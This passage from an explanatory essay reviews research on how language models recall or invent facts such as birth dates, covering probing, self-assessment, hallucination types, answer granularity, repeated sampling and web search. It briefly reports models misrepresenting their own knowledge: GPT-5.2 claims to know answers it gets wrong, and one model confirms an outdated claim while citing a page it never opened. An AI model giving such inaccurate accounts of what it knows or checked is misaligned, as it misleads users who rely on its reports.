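A classifier can also compare several answers to the same question. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used this to look for facts that a model stores but doesn't output. They paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. If a classifier that uses the model's activations ranks more pairs correctly than any score based on its output probabilities, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

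Researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with about 8 or 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. On average, the classifier's measure of knowledge was 40 per cent higher than the best output-based measure, though the gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

When asked which company made the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave BMW, which makes an engine called B58, a probability of 76 per cent. The full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", didn't appear once in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier ranked it first. For 9 per cent of all questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

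This supports the second explanation with a different kind of evidence from the encoding tests on Wikipedia passages. The practical benefit to users is small, however. Choosing the answer the classifier scored highest out of 1,000 raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, because the right answer was often missing from the sample. When Gekhman and colleagues added it by hand, accuracy reached 32.0 per cent. The classifier may also use clues in the answers themselves. For example, "Volvo Buses" is a plausible answer to a question about who built the Volvo B58, whether or not the model has stored that fact.

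Testing birthdays would avoid both difficulties, because a researcher could score all 365 candidate days and no day fits a name better than another. If the true day ranked first much more often than once in 365 among people whose birthdays a model gets wrong, the dates would have to be in the weights. None of the four relations in the study was a birth date, so this test remains to be done.

### Asking the model whether it knows

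People who use a chatbot can't train a classifier, but they can ask it whether it knows something. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tested how reliable the reply is. They put each TriviaQA question to a model in one conversation and asked in a separate one whether it knew the answer, so that an answer it had just given couldn't bias it toward saying yes.

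A model that gets 90 per cent of questions right can answer "yes" every time and be right about itself 90 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues therefore used a measure that such a model can't inflate:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

$H$ is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model output "yes", and $F$ is the same share for wrongly answered ones. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that outputs "yes" equally often in both cases scores 0, and one that separates them almost perfectly scores 2.5 or more. The table's two middle columns are calculated from the published figures.

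| Model | Questions answered correctly (%) | Said yes, when correct (%) | Said yes, when wrong (%) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 95 | 77 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93 | 84 | 53 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 97 | 88 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 23 | 15 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 51 | 71 | 31 | 1.02 |

When asked whether it knew the answer, GPT-5.2 replied "yes" for about three-quarters of the questions it got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious, but when it replied "no", the answer it gave in a separate conversation was right 82 per cent of the time. A "yes" from either model is only weak evidence that its answer is right.

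The last row shows that the ability can improve. Park and colleagues made many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy on its answers and on whether its claims matched them, and moved the weights towards the copies that did best. They also taught a smaller Qwen model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events. The same kind of training then raised its $d'$ on those events from 0.20 to 0.65, although the model had never practised judging its knowledge of them. All the events were fictional, so a general sense that a subject is famous can't explain the result.

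Another test is to show a model a finished statement and ask whether it is false. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had models write true sentences, falsify each one by changing a key word, and then judge in a separate prompt whether a sentence contained misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9 per cent of the false sentences. When it reasoned step by step first, it caught 58.2 per cent, but the share of true sentences it wrongly flagged rose from about 4 to 11 per cent. It did best on geography and companies, where it caught over 80 per cent of the false sentences. It caught fewer than 40 per cent of those about people, even with reasoning.

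These models were already old when they were tested, and the model wrote the falsehoods on request, with the true sentence in front of it, rather than making them by mistake. When Kadotani and colleagues blanked out the false word and had the model fill the gap, it chose that word only 3.2 per cent of the time, against 0.8 per cent by chance. A model that invents a birth date without being asked to gives that date a high probability, so the error may well be harder to catch.

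### False answers that look like recall

A model can get a birthplace wrong by drawing on a real association that doesn't concern the person's birth. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in ordinary text, so a model may give Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined whether the usual signals can catch errors of this kind.

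The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the later tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the wrong answer had depended heavily on the name, and they classed it as an associated hallucination; if it was smaller, they classed it as unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

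The table shows how well each signal separated Llama's correct answers from each kind of error, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Only the unassociated errors are fabrications in the strict sense, and all three signals detected them fairly well. Token probability was no better than chance at detecting the associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's activations reflect whether it is drawing on something it learned about the person, not whether the result is true.

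The method builds in some of this result, since it selects the associated errors by their resemblance to recall. But the two groups also differed in ways that the selection didn't guarantee, such as in the strength of the name's own vector. The good results for fabrications are open to a more serious doubt, because the correct answers were mostly about well-known people and the fabrications mostly about obscure ones. Wikipedia page views alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.87, so a classifier that scores 0.93 may largely be detecting fame. That would make it least reliable for half-known people.

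Associated errors, in contrast, are more common for more famous people. They made up 1 per cent of Llama's answers about the least-viewed people and 14 per cent of those about the most-viewed. The published scores combine all four relations, so we don't know how often a false birth date is an associated error. Such an error could arise if a biography gives several dates and the model attaches the wrong one to the birth.

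Training to decline had the same limit. After training on fabrications, Llama declined 82 per cent of new questions that had led to fabrications, but only 28 per cent of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5 per cent it declined among questions it had answered correctly. Training on the associated errors themselves raised the share of such questions it declined only to 33 per cent. Rewards for abstention, the remedy that follows from the fourth explanation, can't help much with errors when the model's internal activity looks the same as it does during recall.

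### The cost of an imperfect signal

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Even a perfectly calibrated model may lack this ability, like the one imagined earlier that gives every date a 60 per cent chance of being right. In the earlier studies they survey, AUROC, a measure of discrimination, typically fell between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions.

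One simulation used a well-calibrated model that answers 75 per cent of questions correctly and has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent meant withholding 52 per cent of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28 per cent, and it fell below 5 per cent only at 0.95 or above. Developers who don't want to lose that many right answers will release a model that guesses.

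Yona and colleagues suggest that models should express doubt instead of choosing between a flat answer and a refusal. "I'm confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" that it might well give a different one. A model could meet this standard without access to the facts, because these phrases describe how consistent its answers are, not whether they are true. Yona and colleagues would no longer count a suitably hedged error as a hallucination, which changes the definition more than the answer. A hedge such as "Probably 14 March 1879" also doesn't tell a reader whether only the day is in doubt or even the century.

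### Giving the year instead of the day

A model can avoid that ambiguity by leaving out details it can't support. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to do this with dates and places of birth and death. Granularity means how specific an answer is, such as whether it gives a day, a year or a century.

Their dataset, Vital Persons, covers 1,640 prominent people from a list of articles that Wikipedia's editors consider essential. It has 1,639 birth dates, 1,539 death dates, 1,264 birthplaces and 1,280 places of death. For each fact, they sampled 20 answers from a model and looked for the most specific value that at least 16 of them shared. For example, the shared value was 1879 if the answers named different days in that year, or Germany if they named different German cities. They then trained the model to give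 the shared value directly, in wording adapted from its own answers. If the 20 answers had too little in common, they trained it to say "I don't know". They did not use the true dates to choose these targets.

The level of agreement, such as full date or century, varied widely by model. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, 1,318 of the training targets were full dates and 53 were centuries. For LFM2.5 1.2B, a much smaller model from Liquid AI, 89 were full dates and 728 were centuries.

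To score the results, Ellinger and Groh needed a scale on which a correct century is worth less than a correct day. They start from a span of 1,000 years and reward an answer for how far it narrows the span. For a correct answer that covers $w$ years, the score is

$$G = \frac{\ln(1000/w)}{\ln(1000 \times 365)}$$

A day narrows 1,000 years by a factor of 365,000 and scores 1. A year narrows it by a factor of 1,000 and scores 6.91/12.81, or about 0.54. Any wrong answer scores −1, however vague it is, and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right therefore has an expected score, or utility, of

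$$pG - (1-p)$$

which is above zero when $p$ is greater than $1/(1+G)$. Since a vague answer earns less, it needs more certainty to be worth giving at all:

| Answer | Score if right | Confidence needed to beat abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 50% |
| Month and year | 0.73 | 58% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |

Suppose a model is 95 per cent certain of somebody's birth year. If it gives only the year, its expected score is 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05, or 0.46. If it gives a full date that has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $2p - 1$, which is higher only if $p$ is above about 73 per cent. If the model has learned nothing about the day and month, $p$ is 0.95/365, or 0.3 per cent, and it will almost certainly lose a point by naming a day.

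The scale suits an encyclopedia better than some other uses. For example, someone sending a birthday card needs the day and month but not the year, and the scale has no level for that answer.

For places, a correct city scores 1, a region 0.80, a country 0.51 and a continent 0.18. The table gives results for people whom Ellinger and Groh excluded from the training. An answer counted as right if it was true at the level of detail given, so "1879" was right for Einstein's birth date. The last column shows the original model's results with every answer cut back to one fixed level, such as the year.

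| Model | Fact | Right before training (%) | Right after (%) | Utility before | Utility after | Utility at best fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | Dates | 13.8 | 56.0 | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Dates | 38.4 | 69.5 | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Dates | 61.0 | 70.1 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dates | 50.0 | 62.6 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | Places | 31.1 | 47.6 | −0.34 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
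| Ministral 3 3B | Places | 44.1 | 31.9 | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Places | 40.2 | 65.4 | −0.19 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Places | 59.4 | 61.0 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

All four models improved on dates. LFM gained the most, but its final score of 0.03 is hardly better than the 0 it would get by never answering. The three smaller models also improved on places, while Gemma got slightly worse, though the drop could be due to chance. Ministral gave fewer right answers about places after training, but so many fewer wrong ones that its score still rose. Without a penalty for wrong answers, all four models would score lower on places than they did before training.

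Deleting the day and month from all of Gemma's dates would have worked about twice as well as the training. Ellinger and Groh chose this fixed level of detail after seeing the test results, which favours it over the training, but the gap is large.

A control experiment with LFM suggests that the gains come from the agreement rather than from extra practice. LFM scored slightly worse than the untrained model on both dates and places when it was trained on the same 2,045 questions with one of its own answers to each instead of the shared value. A model can thus learn to use the information in agreement among its answers without producing 20 answers each time.

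### Why agreement isn't truth

The American chemist Harold Urey was born on 29 April 1893, but all 20 of Gemma's answers gave his birth year as 1898. The Kenyan leader Jomo Kenyatta died in Mombasa, and all 20 of its answers about him gave the capital, Nairobi, instead. Neither man was among the people used for training, and the trained model also answered 1898 and Nairobi.

Roughly three in ten of the dates Gemma shared for the people set aside for checking the targets must have been wrong. Most of the shared dates were full dates, and their average utility would have been about 0.8 if all of them had been true. The actual average was 0.26, and each error lowers the total by nearly two points. Requiring all 20 answers to agree raised the average only to 0.36.

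Repeated answers all come from the same weights, so their agreement shows how strongly those weights favour one date, but not where the date came from. A model may give the same wrong birthday every time because it learned a misprint, formed a false association or guessed overconfidently about an unfamiliar name. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because at most one of several different birthdays can be right.

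### Asking the same question several times

A user can test for an invented date by asking the same question several times. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which showed that it had no firm date for him. A model guessing evenly across the year would give the same date three times only once in about 133,000 attempts, so three matching answers practically rule out that kind of guess. Matching answers can still be false, because a model that puts half its probability on one wrong date would give that date three times in a row once in eight attempts, and five times in a row once in 32.

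Repeated questions about a date should go into separate conversations, because an earlier answer becomes part of the text from which the model continues. If the year stays the same across the answers while the day changes, the day can't be trusted, but the year may be right. If the software always picks the most likely token, identical wording will produce identical answers whether or not the model has learned the date, so rewording the question is a better test.

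Kalai and colleagues ran a two-answer check on general factual questions. Matching answers were much more reliable than single ones, but 13 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's matching answers and 25 per cent of GPT-5's were still wrong.

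## Whether looking the fact up settles the matter

A search brings in text from outside the model's weights, which asking the model again does not. It can therefore supply a birth date the model never learned or correct one it learned wrongly. But the search has to find the right page about the right person, and the model has to use it.

### From a question to a cited date

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot with a search tool when the village architect from the earlier example was born. To answer from a document, the system has to get through six steps:

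1. Decide to search. The model outputs either an answer or a search request, which other software carries out.
2. Write the query. The architect's name alone may bring up dozens of people, so a good query adds his profession and his village.
3. Settle which person is meant. If the results include a footballer of the same name, the system has to discard him.
4. Fetch passages. A search engine returns titles with short extracts, known as snippets, and the system can open the pages behind them. A program called a retriever picks the passages closest to the question, either by matching words or by comparing vectors.
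5. Read off the value. The software adds the passages to the prompt, and the model has to pick out the date of birth from among dates of baptism, marriage and death.
6. Cite the page, so that the user can check the date.

When a model can look up a birth date, its weights don't have to contain it. The model only has to extract the date from a sentence such as "He was born on 12 May", and it was trained on millions of similar sentences. Lookup matters most for rare facts, because a single online obituary is enough to supply the date.

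Patrick Lewis and others gave this method its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation, in a 2020 paper. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen and colleagues tested when it helps.

### Obscure and well-known subjects

The PopQA test has about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of facts, including "In what city was [name] born?" Monthly Wikipedia page views were used to measure how well known each subject was. A retriever could add one paragraph from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia before each question.

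Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. GPT-3, the strongest model in the test, correctly answered 19 per cent of the 4,000 questions about the most obscure subjects from memory, and a much smaller open model with retrieval did better. For well-known subjects, GPT-3's memory was at least as accurate as retrieval.

Over all the questions, retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy from 34 to 41 per cent. It corrected 17 per cent of the answers and spoiled 10 per cent. Mallen and colleagues also reported how often the retrieved paragraph contained the answer, and from their figures we can calculate what happened in each case:

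| Retrieved paragraph | Share of questions (%) | Right from memory (%) | Right with the paragraph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 42 | 51 | 84 |
| Doesn't contain it | 58 | 22 | 10 |

A useless paragraph thus cut the number of right answers by about half. Let $f$ be the chance that the paragraph contains the answer, $r$ the chance that the model then gives it, and $g$ the chance that the model is right anyway when the paragraph is no use. The accuracy with retrieval is

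$$f\,r + (1-f)\,g$$

With the figures in the table, this is 0.42 × 0.84 + 0.58 × 0.10, or 0.41. For a stranger's birthday, $g$ is 1/365, so a correct answer depends almost entirely on finding the right passage. The model recalls Einstein's birthday correctly almost every time, and an irrelevant passage can only lower its accuracy.

Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed adaptive retrieval, which looks up a fact only if the subject's page views fall below a threshold. They used practice questions to set a separate threshold for each kind of fact. The best version reached 46.5 per cent accuracy, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all subjects alike. Adaptive retrieval also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by as much as half. Small models gained little because they remembered so few facts that they had to look up nearly everything.

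### The same models with and without search

Current systems write their own queries and can search again if the first attempt fails. Three recent studies ran the same models with and without search.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) used 783 questions about dated facts, such as who ran a company in a given year. All the facts were older than the models' training cut-offs, and the published results come from tests in August 2026. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gave two small models a search tool for French trivia questions. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) asked multiple-choice questions about news from two days in November 2025. The models had almost certainly not seen this news in training, so right answers without search must partly come from guessing among the options.

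| Questions | Model | Right without search (%) | Right with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated facts (Kale) | GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 |
| Dated facts (Kale) | GPT-5 mini | 52.3 | 84.6 |
| Dated facts (Kale) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 |
| Dated facts (Kale) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 |
| French trivia (*When Trivia Is Not Trivial*) | Qwen3.5 9B | 47 | 79 |
| French trivia (*When Trivia Is Not Trivial*) | Llama 3.1 8B | 51 | 63 |
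| News (Pathirage and Srijomkwan) | GPT-5 mini | 37 | 83 |
| News (Pathirage and Srijomkwan) | Grok 4 Fast | 24 | 83 |
| News (Pathirage and Srijomkwan) | Mistral Small | 39 | 42 |

Every model improved with search, though Mistral Small barely did because it seldom searched. In Kale's test, Haiku with search did as well as Sonnet did from memory. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) also reports that a smaller model with search did much better on short factual questions than a larger one without it.

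Search also introduces fewer errors for each one it corrects than it did in 2022. Haiku searched on 681 of Kale's questions. It corrected 295 answers that had been wrong without search and got 33 wrong that had been right, or about nine corrections for each new error. On PopQA, GPT-3 made fewer than two corrections for each new error. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is rough. Another 143 of Haiku's answers were wrong both with and without search.

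Kale's annotators examined why answers were still wrong after a search and found that most failures occurred before the model had a suitable page. Poor queries caused 50 to 60 per cent of the failures, depending on the model, and poor sources caused 23 to 40 per cent. The model failed to use good evidence correctly in only 11 to 17 per cent.

Search has nearly eliminated errors on SimpleQA. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1 per cent for GPT-5 with thinking and web search, and about 3 per cent of the test's reference answers may be wrong. GPT-5 got 49 per cent without search in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, although the settings weren't identical.

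Fan and colleagues' own benchmark, *HALLUHARD*, is much harder. It consists of conversations about law, medicine, research and programming in which the model has to cite sources. Web search cut the average hallucination rate from 60.0 to 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8 to 38.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 with thinking. On research questions, GPT-5.2's rate of faulty references fell from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent, but the share of claims that the cited work didn't support fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent. Many of those works were PDF files that the models couldn't open from the links. A birth date is usually easier to find because it tends to be in the first line of a web page, but a genuine link doesn't guarantee that the page contains the date.

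### Musicians missing from Wikidata

Most of these questions have answers that are easy to find online. *Lost and Found* (Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025, accepted by the *Semantic Web Journal*) tested retrieval on people named in British music periodicals from 1823 to 1900, who left much less of a record. Of the women, 55 per cent had no Wikidata entry, compared with 27 per cent of the men.

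The researchers combined six models with six retrievers, which each supplied three passages from the periodicals, and also ran every model without passages. They asked about 492 people with a Wikidata entry and 113 without one. Annotators searched the periodicals and the web for the correct answers about the 113, and found an occupation for 105 of them but a reliable date of birth for only 17.

The scores combine precision $P$, the share of the system's answers that are right, with coverage $C$, the share of known answers that it finds. (Researchers usually call the latter recall, which has a different meaning here.) The combined score, F1, is

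$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

and runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the best score that any combination reached, as given in the version first submitted to the journal. A date counts as right if the year is right.

| Attribute | People in Wikidata | People not in Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Family name | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Occupation | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Date of birth | 0.62 | 0.18 |
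| Given name | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Country of citizenship | 0.47 | 0.75 |

These are the best of dozens of results, so they overstate how well the method usually works. For country of citizenship, scores for people outside Wikidata ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, depending on the model and the retriever.

The passages helped with occupations, because the periodicals reported who sang and who conducted. For people outside Wikidata, they raised Llama 3.3 70B's occupation score from 0.55 to as much as 0.68. But concert reviews rarely include a singer's birth date. Llama achieved the best date score for people in Wikidata, 0.62, without any passages, so it must have relied on what it learned in training.

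The passages did help Llama place people in the right century. Without them, it gave the right century for 11 of the 17 people with a known date and the exact date for two. With passages from one of the retrievers, it gave the right century for 14, but still the exact date for only two.

The low scores for people outside Wikidata are mostly due to guessing. Judging from its precision and coverage, Llama gave about 100 dates for the 113 people, with or without passages, although annotators had found only 17. The scoring counts the extra dates as errors. A few may be correct even though the annotators couldn't find them, but most are probably fabricated. Llama may have guessed partly because the prompt didn't mention the option of answering "unknown". Gemma 2 27B gave fewer dates. With its best retriever it gave about 16, and three had the right year, which was enough for the top score of 0.18.

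The researchers also tried accepting a date only if at least half of the answers from all the models agreed on it. For people in Wikidata, 91 per cent of the accepted dates had the right year, but only a fifth of the people had an accepted date. Of the 17 people not in Wikidata, one had an accepted date, and it was right.

### Wrong people and copied mistakes

A passage can contain someone else's date of birth. The sample prompt in *Lost and Found* asks for the occupation of a violinist named Gavinies. One of its three passages is about another violinist, "Pagin, born in 1730", and this is the only birth year in any of them. A model that had to give Gavinies's birth year from the same passages could easily choose 1730.

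Shared names cause similar trouble. One PopQA question asks in what city Paris was born, and the expected answer is San Francisco, because Paris here is a rapper's stage name. Wikipedia tells some namesakes apart by their year of birth, as in the title "Maksim Fyodorov (footballer, born 1989)", which doesn't help someone who is trying to find that year.

Software tends to pick the best-known person in such cases. Graciotti (2026), in *Long-tail knowledge extraction from historical documents*, found that programs working on old music magazines often return popular matches that make no sense for the period. Adding rules based on facts already in a database reduced this bias. Such a rule could, for example, reject anyone born after the magazine was printed.

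Even the right page may give the wrong date. For Agnes Larkcom, a soprano without a Wikidata entry, Graciotti and colleagues list 1865 as the year of birth and cite a web page as additional evidence. But *The Musical Times* named her among the "highly commended" in 1876, when she would have been ten or eleven. Perhaps someone swapped two digits and she was born in 1856. If so, a system would score a point for copying the mistake and lose one for finding the true year.

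Checking more websites helps only if they got the date independently. If a newspaper misprinted an architect's birthday as 21 May and ten family-history sites copied it, a search will find eleven pages that agree on the wrong day. His birth certificate would be better evidence than all of them.

Two sources can also disagree when neither is mistaken. Isaac Newton was born on 25 December 1642 by the calendar then in use in England, and on 4 January 1643 by the modern one. A system that picks one of these dates should also give the calendar.

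### When memory overrides the page

A model may have access to the right page and still give a different answer from memory. Walters, Chen and Toni studied this in *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, including 43 about people who had died. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was head of PayPal. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's website. Chriss's successor had taken over five months earlier.

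Luna opened no page in 53.6 per cent of its searches. Across seven model configurations given the same search results, 6.4 per cent of answers based only on snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3 per cent of answers that cited a page the model had opened. For questions about athletes, 20.2 per cent of the open models' answers from snippets were out of date, compared with 2.1 per cent of their answers that cited an opened page.

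Walters and colleagues put the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt to test whether models accepted outdated claims because they hadn't read it. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the page itself, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims, and it opened no page in those 14 cases. With the page in the prompt, it accepted none. Qwen3 8B still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16.

Birth dates don't change, so a model's answer won't be outdated, but a false date in its weights can still influence its answer after a lookup, just as an outdated fact can. Gemma 4 31B kept giving Harold Urey's birth year as 1898. If it opened a page with the correct year, 1893, it would probably use that year, but if it saw only a snippet without the year, it might well repeat its mistake.

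Walters and colleagues also examined the internal layers of three models as they chose between a footballer's old club and his new one. When Qwen3 8B wrongly gave the old club, the new club had ranked higher for part of the upper layers before the old club overtook it in the last few. The page had therefore influenced the model without changing its answer. The prompts in this test also stated the old club as a fact, so the page conflicted with the prompt as well as with the model's memory.

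A reader can catch an outdated answer by following its citation. On open questions that asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that contradicted the answer.

### When to search

One argument for better recall is convenience. An answer from memory is immediate and needs no connection, whereas looking up each of the twenty facts that a short biography may contain would be slow. Retrieval also depends on knowledge. A model that has learned that the architect worked in a particular village can write a better query and is more likely to detect when a result is about the wrong man. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), where every model used the same search engine, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest but searched less than other top models. This is consistent with the argument, although the model may simply have written better queries.

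The case for searching is stronger for a birthday, because a single page can supply the date and give the user something to check. Searching is also cheap, at about one cent per search according to Kale. GPT-5 made 801 searches on the 783 questions and got about 119 more of them right, so each additional right answer cost about seven cents. Delay and misleading pages are better reasons to skip a search than the price.

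If $p$ is the chance that the answer from memory is right, $q$ the chance that the looked-up answer is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of searching, including the delay, a search is worthwhile when

$$(q - p)\,L > c$$

Looking up Einstein's birthday gains little, but for an obscure person's birthday even a mediocre search is worth the wait. Estimating $p$ is difficult for people who are neither famous nor obscure.

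Letting the model decide when to search gives uneven results. Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90 per cent of questions about recent news and only 1 per cent of textbook questions. But they relied partly on cues such as a year or the word "recent". On a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching and then answering correctly, they scored about 0.84 on questions with such a cue and just under 0.6 on those without. A question like "When was he born?" has no such cue. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions and answered 38 of those 39 correctly. On 90 of the others, it chose "not enough information" without using the search tool, which could have supplied the missing information.

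A simple program that always searches can do better than a model's built-in search. Kale compared the two methods on 288 questions whose answers had recently changed. The program ran a Google search for every question and gave the model a summary of the top two results. GPT-5 got 71.4 per cent right with its own search and 90.9 per cent with the program. The two methods used different search engines, which may explain some of the difference.

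A system could decide whether to look a fact up based on the kind of fact. It might answer a question about nationality from memory, but look up every exact date of birth unless the person is very famous. Page views, as in adaptive retrieval, are one way to measure fame, but the system must first identify the person, and the method fails for anyone without a page. The system could also use the confidence signals discussed earlier. If it uses the model's stated confidence, it should ask for it with search switched off. In Kale's test, the average gap between GPT-5 mini's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 10 to 27 percentage points when search was available.

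After the search, the system can compare the page with the model's memory. If both give 12 May, the page is probably about the right man, because a guess would rarely match it, though both could repeat the same misprint. If the dates differ, the system should check a second source that didn't copy the first. If no page gives a date, it should say that it found none. It can still offer an estimate that the sources support, such as a decade inferred from the architect's first buildings, as long as it labels it as an estimate.
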